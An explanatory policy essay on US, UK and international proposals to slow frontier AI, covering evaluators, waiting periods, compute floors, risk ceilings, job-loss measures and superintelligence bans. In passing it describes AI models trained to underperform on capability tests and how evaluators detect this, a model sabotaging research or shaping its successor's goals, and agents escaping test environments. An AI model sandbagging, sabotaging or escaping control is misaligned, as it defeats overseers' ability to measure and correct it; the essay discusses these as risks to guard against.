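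Evaluators can slow AI development only by making other rules enforceable. A limit on training or internal use does little if nobody outside the company can detect a breach. Evaluators therefore need to see what the company's chips are running, which models its researchers use and for what, and what warnings staff raise internally. A company could frustrate them by moving sensitive work to a team or contractor outside their access, overwhelming them with irrelevant records, or hiring them afterwards at generous salaries. The rule would need to give evaluators the right to inspect the work wherever the company moves it, and a regulator to report to that can act on their findings.

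Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since begun working with them. That makes the idea credible, but a company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave unless the law requires it to keep them.

### Amodei's five principles for a law

The November essay turns these ideas into the outline of a statute for companies at or near the frontier. When the essay appeared, US legislation on AI had largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that the Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

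Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start to train it or to use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
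- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

The first three principles would mainly give the government information and a way to act on it, while the other two would limit speed directly. The fifth is the most powerful but also the least defined, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a matching gain in safety, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

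Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him adding that obeying the statute should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. The risk of lawsuits would give companies a reason to do more than the statute requires when its details become outdated.

### A temporary pause

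*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project the week after the July letter, gives the most detailed set of options for limiting the speed of AI development. The group, which forecasts how AI might develop, describes four options: a temporary pause, floors on how companies use their compute, a lag on the models they use for research, and a ceiling on risk. It would start with whatever is simplest to enforce and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run. It would use either the compute floors or the lag, but not both.

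A pause would forbid companies from improving their most capable models, including unreleased ones. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Training a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time, so an inspector who can see what the chips are doing would be unlikely to miss a secret training run. Companies would still earn money from their existing models.

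Companies could also keep preparing during a pause by stockpiling data for later training and finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Progress might then jump when the pause ended. The project thinks the US government could impose a pause with almost no preparation, but regards it as a stopgap until officials are ready to enforce a rule that lets training resume. It estimates that a slowdown in the United States alone could gain at most about a year before China caught up.

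### Floors on how companies use compute

Compute floors would let a company keep training models, but only with a small share of its compute. It would have to use at least 70% for serving outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

The inspector's first task is to confirm that computing power counted as customer service doesn't contribute to the next model. A company might pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back, or it might train on records of its customers' conversations. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. It suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce these bans if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer embedded evaluators.

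The safety floor raises a harder problem because much research improves both safety and capability, so a regulator will struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The project would require companies to publish the results of research done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so.

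However, researchers who must publish their code may avoid the company's newest methods, which most need study. The project would start with a floor of about 5% and allow companies to withhold some details, such as a model's architecture. It would raise the floor to 25% only once the arrangement was producing more safety than capability.

Percentages also become less effective over time as companies acquire more chips. If a company acquired ten times as many, 5% of its new supply would provide as much compute as half of its original supply. The project wants the government to measure the capability of internal models regularly and adjust the floors. A company might respond by making its models underperform on these tests. The project thinks evaluators could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by looking for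 signs that the company had trained the model to hide it.

The project modeled the floors as taking effect once AI could fully automate software engineering, and assumed that discoveries from the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. In the model, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project would prefer to have it later, when each advance is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

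### A nine-month lag on models used for research

A lag rule lets a company train any model it likes but restricts which AI models it may use to help. The project suggests that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should assist with AI research. This weakens the loop in recursive self-improvement, because a company has to wait before using each new model to speed up work on its successor.

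In the project's model, the lag allows faster progress than the compute floors while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once it is strong. This is because the lag stays at nine months while the amount AI improves in that time varies. Researchers with nine-month-old models are only slightly worse off if progress is slow, but if AI begins to improve itself, those models fall far behind the newest ones and the lag becomes a serious obstacle. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should therefore have less reason to object to the rule, since on their view it would slow progress only slightly.

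The lag would also delay any chance for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. And companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, reversing current practice and giving society earlier warning of what AI can do.

Enforcement is more intrusive than it is for a pause. An inspector has to look at what the newest models are doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. A company could describe AI research as product development or ordinary software maintenance, or have the new model write training data for the old one. The law would also need to define when a model has finished training, since developers often keep adjusting models after the main training run. The project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies used them as loopholes.

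### Anthropic's 14-day waiting period

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the lag. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

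He describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's latest model. They found that a 60-day wait after each new AI model, the shorter end of Amodei's range for a law, would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

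The delays are short because a company's researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they were already using, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If research stopped instead, six generations of models with a 60-day wait each would add 360 days. The project's nine-month lag should delay research considerably more than a 60-day wait, since researchers would have to use older models.

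Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not buy the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Their figures depend on one model of how AI progresses, and Amodei offers the waiting period as one of several measures. Still, the other four principles would have to make up the large difference between four months and a year. Critics including Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, find the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate.

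*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) describes a stricter rule that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed. Patel would start the clock only when a company releases the model to the public. He reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than letting customers use it, so a company that does not trust the model with customers should not trust it with research either. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its defences against misuse. Under Patel's rule, the clock for those models would not start until the pause ended.

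Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone despite competition. But Amodei believes the world may need a year or two, so the delay also suggests how little time a company thinks it can give up.

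### A ceiling on risk

Supporters of compute floors and lags want to reduce risk, but these rules limit speed instead. A company could be reckless while moving slowly, or move quickly with a safe design. The AI Futures Project therefore regards a risk ceiling as the best rule in principle. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a legal limit.

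The project's example of a limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it admits is enormously high by the standards of aviation. A company close to the limit could slow down, or it could lower its estimated risk by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning humans can read, monitoring its internal agents more closely, or giving a named employee the authority to shut down a model that misbehaves. Under compute floors and lags, a company gets no credit for such measures. In the project's scenario, the ceiling cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are illustrative guesses.

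Assessors would have to examine the company's models, training plans, and security, judge whether managers would follow their emergency procedures, and then combine their findings into a number. METR already assesses frontier companies that volunteer, but its risk report contains no such number, and nobody has shown that different assessors would reach similar numbers.

That leaves assessors open to pressure. An assessor who estimates the risk at 0.9% rather than 1.1% is making a judgment that a company has a strong reason to influence, whereas an inspector who finds a forbidden training run has evidence that anyone can check. A government could also lean on assessors to punish a company it disliked. The project concedes that a badly run risk ceiling could be worse than cruder rules, partly because it might displace them. The ceiling also rewards companies for keeping risk low in the near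 future, which may do little to encourage research whose benefits are years away.

### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI aggressively from roughly the milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point, a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Median forecasts by the project's members for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

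In August they disagreed about whether to start sooner. Some thought starting an aggressive slowdown immediately would clearly be good, and others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. They disagreed partly because their forecasts differed and partly because they were unsure what an early start would achieve. An early start mostly lengthens the time before the milestone and adds less to the more dangerous period after it. It might also use up some of the American lead over China that a later slowdown would need, although a slower pace would give companies time to protect their models from theft.

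Waiting is risky because the government might change its mind, or officials might argue about whether AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives inspectors practice. At least for mild measures, the case for starting early seems stronger than the case for saving the effort until later, because the history of AI law gives little reason to expect a complicated new system to work on its first day.

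By December the project's public advice had become more urgent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. This goes well beyond what Amodei wants.

The whole team had agreed in August that the government should begin with trials. They recommended a safety floor of 5% to 20% of compute, partly to work out how much companies must publish. Officials could also choose embedded evaluators and settle their access in advance, so that negotiations between companies and the government over access would not delay a later limit on speed.

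## The view that law can reduce disruption even if it delays nothing

Compute floors, lags and waiting periods achieve nothing unless they slow AI. A second argument for legislation is that a society that has prepared for advanced AI should suffer less than one that has not, even if laws do not delay the technology.

Pacing laws slow the change that people have to adapt to, while preparation helps people adapt faster. A country can therefore prepare even if it has no power over the companies that build frontier models. Portugal, for example, can't tell OpenAI when to train its next model, but it can repair its hospitals' software and modernise its unemployment offices.

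This view is mainly about disruption. Preparation can't help people recover from a permanent loss of control, though it might make one slightly less likely, because AI agents that escape from a test environment can do less if the owners of other computers have already fixed the security flaws in them.

### Early warning

Many of the events that would warn the public happen inside AI companies. Companies use the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Disclosure laws require a company to describe its risks and safeguards in advance, and incident-reporting laws require it to tell officials when something goes wrong. A bank that learns how AI agents broke into another company can check whether the same method would work on its own systems.

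The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Congress to require both. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set out its proposals and point to three federal bills that would put much of this into law. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and say whether it involved internal use of a model. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an unreleased model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. The third bill would protect employees who reveal dangers. Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily share more of the science behind their models' capabilities, but would not force them to publish it.

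A reporting duty needs a definition of an incident that is broad enough to capture warnings but narrow enough that officials aren't overwhelmed by trivial reports. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Companies can also report incidents voluntarily. OpenAI was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same article, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that writes its own reporting policy also decides which incidents are serious, so a voluntary policy is a poor substitute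 for a legal duty.

### Releasing models before using them for research

People also learn what AI can do by using it. The AI Futures Project's proposed lag on research models would probably lead companies to release a model before using it for research, which the project sees as a second benefit of the lag.

AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that when a company uses a strong model privately for months, it can build the successor before outsiders have seen the first one. The public has to adapt to a larger jump at short notice. If the company releases each model first, schools, courts and security teams encounter it before it has helped to build the next. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. Sharing a model with a few chosen outsiders gives them some warning, but it doesn't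 show everyone else what is coming.

Early release also gives criminals the model sooner. The same post acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public model lets rival companies speed up their own research. It still leans towards release, but says this could easily change. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, as Häggström quotes it, does not require the company to release anything, so it could wait two weeks and then start research with a model the public has never seen.

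### Amodei's proposals on job loss

In his June essay, Amodei argues that AI may replace human thinking more broadly than any earlier technology did, and change the economy faster. The economy could then grow very quickly while many people permanently lost their jobs, and the hard problem would be sharing the gains. He thinks there is a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss whatever companies do. He makes four main proposals.

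The first is measurement. Anthropic tracks how people use Claude at work, but governments have data on wages and employment that no AI company can see. Anthropic (2026) also calls for a small government unit in the economic policy framework published alongside the essay. The unit would track AI in each sector of the economy, test whether institutions could absorb a shock, and flag the signs that should trigger a response.

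The second is wage insurance. If a paralegal on $60,000 a year loses her job and takes another at $45,000, the government pays some or all of the $15,000 difference for a limited time. This encourages her to start a new career early, when she might otherwise hold out for a job like her old one.

Amodei's third proposal would reward employers for keeping their staff. Anthropic suggests tax credits lasting several years for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles. It acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and attract fraud. Amodei would accept these drawbacks because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset them.

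The last is long-term income support, in case AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. The government might pay everyone a universal basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. It could also give people investment accounts, so that they own part of the growing economy.

Anthropic ties the measures to the unemployment rate:

| US unemployment | Main responses |
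|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, retention credits, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income replacement, new taxes, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

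For the last row, Anthropic names basic income and public wealth funds as options to study but does not yet endorse them. Evidence on the more familiar tools is mixed.

Amodei says that policy can be most helpful in "buying us time" by slowing job loss and supporting the people it affects. Society would use the time to work out how people can find purpose if they work less. He also seeks to pace frontier AI development, but these policies would slow only the replacement of workers.

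A retention credit probably delays job losses mostly early on. An employer who would save $5,000 a year by replacing a clerk with software will keep the clerk for an $8,000 credit, but an employer who would save $30,000 will not. As AI becomes cheaper and better, the credit has to grow or it stops working. Anthropic recognises this limit and would support regulations that manage the pace of displacement if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. Those regulations, like limits on AI development, would have to bind every company at once.

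Officials would also have to judge whether the job losses were temporary. Retention credits make sense if displaced workers will soon be in demand again. If demand for labour has fallen permanently, the credits tie people's incomes more tightly to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures in that case. Temporary and permanent losses could look the same for the first year or two.

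Some preparation has to start before the damage is visible. Investment accounts need years to grow. Many US states pay unemployment benefits through old computer systems that were overwhelmed by claims during the COVID-19 pandemic and took months to apply emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests extending benefits automatically, and uniformly across states, when unemployment passes a set level. An automatic trigger is a good solution to slow legislatures because Congress would only have to vote once, and benefits would be extended in later shocks without another vote.

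AI's damage to employment is still hard to find in the data. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory, drawing on 18 months of the company's research, had seen no significant impact in the United States by July, though Anthropic's framework cites weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. Amodei stressed in May that automating 90% of a job might let people do far more of the remaining 10%, but a month later he again warned of lasting losses. This uncertainty strengthens the case for measurement and automatic triggers more than the case for a permanent basic income, because measurement and triggers cost little if the losses never come.

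Anthropic sells the technology that may displace these workers, so it has an interest in solutions that don't reduce its sales and that spread the cost among taxpayers. It says it will pay its fair share, and it committed $200 million in June, though Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money. Brookings describes proposals that would shift more of the cost to companies that use AI, by taxing them on the amount they use and stopping the tax code from inadvertently encouraging automation.

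### Hardening software and defences against disease

Fist and colleagues define AI resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major AI-driven disruptions. They argue that better resilience could raise the capability level at which slowing AI becomes necessary. They suggest that the US government might not have restricted Claude Fable after its release if important software had been secure at the start of 2026 and experts had been able to repair new flaws quickly. Restrictions on American models offer only temporary protection. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare.

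They recommend a three-year national programme, Operation Patchlight, to make software more secure. It would give defenders of critical infrastructure free computing power and AI tools to find and fix flaws in open-source code (code anyone may read and reuse) before attackers exploit them. Another project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of security flaws. They also want internet, cloud and financial companies to pool their records, because a campaign against thousands of targets is easier to recognise when defenders can see more than one target.

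Biological defences take longer to build because they require factories, stockpiles and ventilation, which AI can't produce overnight. AI can, however, supply the information and practical know-how that an attacker mainly needs. Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is still in dispute, and the measured effect was not significant in mid-2025. Fist and colleagues would prepare anyway because the defences are slow to build. They want companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders, and they want $80 million a year for a system that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and among travellers. They would also stockpile respirators and keep factories ready to make medicines for an unknown disease. Much of this would be useful in an ordinary pandemic, even if AI never contributed to an attack.

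### Emergency plans and clear authority

In a fast-moving emergency, officials lose time if they must first settle who is in charge. Fist and colleagues want the White House to assign roles in advance. The Department of Commerce, which houses the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would lead on frontier AI. CAISI would give technical advice to the health, cybersecurity and financial agencies, which would each manage the risks in their own field. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior official.

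CAISI would also write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI capabilities. These would set thresholds of unacceptable risk and set out the response when an AI system crosses one, including how companies could move staff and computing power to safety and defence. Without such a plan, officials would have to work out their response while the models were still improving.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh suggests that the government recruit a reserve corps of AI specialists whom it could call on at short notice to carry out its plans. He warns that federal salaries are low by industry standards and that rigid management would put off good candidates. He also notes that some useful measures need a long lead time, so the government should start those first.

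### Public trust

People who believe nobody is in charge may ignore official advice, or demand whatever measure looks toughest. The Institute for Progress fears that a political backlash against disruption could produce badly reasoned laws, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is already largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. He rejects the industry's idea that AI needs better marketing, because he thinks people are right that the risks are real.

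On this view, visible preparation calms people by giving them evidence that the government is coping. A laid-off worker who receives a payment within a week has better evidence of this than any speech could offer. But a government can also announce a plan it has not funded, and the public would then discover during an emergency that its trust was misplaced.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developed ten scenarios of how AI might change society and then concluded in *The closing window for AI governance* that the AI Act covers only part of the problem. The paper lists defence, the concentration of power and labour market disruption among the matters outside the Act's scope. The think tank also expects current AI systems to be highly disruptive even without further breakthroughs, and warns that policymakers underestimate how strongly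 people may resist.

The centre recommends that governments employ more technical experts, change their procedures so they can revise policies quickly, and add numerical forecasts to their scenario exercises. These changes would improve almost any policy, but they don't include measures to help workers who lose their jobs, such as translators. The gap in the AI Act is less alarming because European countries have their own unemployment insurance and employment laws. Those systems might still fail if job losses came much faster than their designers expected, so governments have good reason to test them in advance.

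### An illustration: a sudden rise in cyberattacks

An invented example shows how the measures could work together. Suppose that 2,000 hospitals and clinics run the same scheduling program. A new AI model that anyone can download lets criminals exploit a flaw in the program, and they break into 20 of the hospitals and clinics a day until all of them have installed a fix. The model appears on the same date whether or not the country has prepared.

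In the prepared country, the first victims must report the attack within 72 hours. By day 4, officials have seen the pattern and alerted the program's maker, which has engineers and AI tools ready to repair the flaw. The company issues a fix on day 6, and hospital staff finish installing it by day 10. By then, the criminals have broken into about 200 hospitals. Most of these hospitals keep treating patients because one agency is coordinating the response and staff have practised working on paper.

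In the unprepared country, victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Officials notice the pattern on day 20, and two agencies argue about which should lead. The maker issues a fix on day 30, and overworked hospital staff need another 30 days to install it. The criminals break into about 1,200 hospitals, many of which close because nobody knows how to work without the computers.

Reporting and patching reduce the number of victims, while the emergency plan reduces the harm to each. If one part is missing, much of the benefit of the others can be lost. If the fix came on day 6 but hospitals still took 30 days to install it, the criminals would break into about 720 hospitals. Real attacks would not match these figures so neatly, partly because other criminals also learn where to look when a public warning is issued before a fix exists.

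### Whether preparation speeds up adoption

Preparation might encourage faster adoption of AI and so add to the disruption. An employer faces less protest over layoffs if the state supports the people who lose their jobs, and a hospital that trusts its security may hand more tasks to AI. The Institute for Progress welcomes faster adoption. Its criteria for a good policy include slowing the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeding it up.

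Income support makes layoffs easier to accept, while retention credits give employers a reason to avoid them. Faster adoption does not necessarily leave people worse off. If preparation caused AI to displace 10% more workers each year but doubled the share who soon found good new jobs, fewer people would end up in long-term unemployment, unless very few had been finding such jobs before.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns gradual loss of control, because people can still hand over control to AI even if the transition is comfortable. A basic income funded by taxes on AI companies could give the state less reason to listen to its citizens, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Investment accounts might weaken this effect a little, since people would own their share instead of depending on a yearly government decision.

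Some people instead want to slow AI itself so that society can adapt. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that rapid change will strain already fragile social infrastructure, and that only government can slow companies driven by competition and debt.

### Whether jobs distract from loss of control

Politicians are more familiar with unemployment than with loss of control, and the two issues compete for a legislature's limited time. A government could pass wage insurance, tell voters that it has dealt with AI, and leave frontier models unregulated.

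Law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reply that attention to present harms and attention to future ones mostly reinforce each other. Legislators can amend a law on present harms to cover new dangers instead of starting again. Some safeguards also serve both purposes. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses may discover that it produces abusive text and that people can easily manipulate it into something worse. Fear of a future catastrophe can also win support for rules that protect people from discrimination or loss of privacy today.

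Their reply works well for incident reporting, model testing and expert staff, which help with both disruption and loss of control. It works less well for wage insurance, which does not help contain an AI agent. Legislators could pass the two kinds of law separately, and Amodei has kept them apart in his proposals. His June essay covered both jobs and dangerous models, but the five principles for frontier legislation that he published in November do not mention jobs. Separate bills still compete for legislators' time, and anyone who expects a permanent loss of control within a few years will think time spent on wage insurance is badly used.

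## The view that only a halt would be enough

Some people who fear a permanent loss of control think a waiting period for new models would do little more to prevent it than wage insurance would. They accept much of what Amodei says about the danger but reject his remedy. In their view, a law that delays dangerous AI by a few months would hardly change the outcome, because nobody will learn to control a superintelligence in that time.

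### The AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei

Lifland published the AI Futures Project's reply on 1 December, a day after Amodei's second essay. The project argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research. The American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", and the project had already estimated that slowing down only in the United States would gain about a year at most. It concludes that a very low risk probably requires an international agreement.

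The project wants the United States to pause AI research and development, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. The project is therefore no more willing than Amodei to let China win. But a pause during long negotiations would use up some of the American lead that this fallback depends on.

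Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown would be enough. This is a little unfair, because the third step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments. The difference is that Amodei would negotiate while development continued, whereas the project would stop development first.

The project also modelled the effects of Amodei's measures. A wait of 60 to 90 days after every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company's six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because its other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the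 gain. All these estimated delays are medians of wide ranges.

Lifland still calls waiting periods promising and asks for longer ones. He also supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He expects endless arguments over which models the government should block, because risk assessment is poor, but he would rather give officials the power to block models than trust companies to judge their own projects.

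Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reached a similar conclusion about the 14-day wait. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic from the start of rapid self-improvement to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. If all progress ceased during each wait, the waits would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this estimate generous because there may be fewer than six generations left.

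Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85, and that the only safe course is to stop. He wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. People who want a law to halt development don't have to support Anthropic stopping alone, because a law would stop its competitors too.

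### The American bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

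The first definition is very broad. Frontier models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the permanent ban covers products now on sale. The second is closer to what the sponsors fear, but evaluators can hardly test for that ability directly and would have to infer it from lesser skills. The bill lists some of these skills as "precursor characteristics" and bans systems that display them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

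A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Delays by officials usually help the companies they are supposed to regulate, but under this bill delays would prolong the pause. Congress could make the pause indefinite by failing to fund the department.

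People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Unlike an ordinary fine, a penalty that severe might outweigh the gain from racing.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one, with Democrats in control of both houses. President Trump could still veto it. Roll Call quotes him telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a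 campaign group that shares the sponsors' fears and praised them, called for "a more measured approach".

Support might also come from the right. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, already oppose data centres together.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted it. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The next warning might come too late to act on. ControlAI does not expect a British ban to be enough, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents one as a first step towards an international agreement.

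The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. It is much closer to describing loss of control than the first American definition, and it would not cover a highly intelligent system that could not resist the authorities.

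A ban on the finished system might take effect too late, so the draft also restricts the work leading up to it. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against improving an AI system's ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money, and develop dangerous technology. Cloud companies and other large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems. A minister could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule.

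The draft bans automated AI research if no person has specified or approved the plans before each important stage. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, even if the research doesn't produce superintelligence. A company could comply by having an employee approve research that nobody there fully understood, which is how people might gradually lose control.

More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting the bill, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government said that a ban was not the right approach, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs very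 rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The draft would apply only to work done in or directed from the United Kingdom. It would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but most frontier companies are American or Chinese. Its most useful provision may therefore be the one requiring ministers to seek a treaty. Sobel also wants Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek one.

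### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has drafted such a treaty. Lifland cites it as one of two possible models for the deal he wants. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing AI. They want the halt to be worldwide, because a halt by those two countries alone would last only until a third caught up.

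The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level in the American bill. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

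To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips by tracing sales, watching electricity use, and relying on whistleblowers and spies. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many universities and small companies. Inspectors would have physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

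Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> a little over four years later, and its developer would no longer need approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people are skilled enough to do this research, so governments might be able to check on them through interviews and intelligence work. Specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

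Countries that broke the rules would first face sanctions and, if those failed, more forceful disruption of their projects. The restrictions would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of this might include several years of success on alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer to plan for a long halt because leaders could always end it early.

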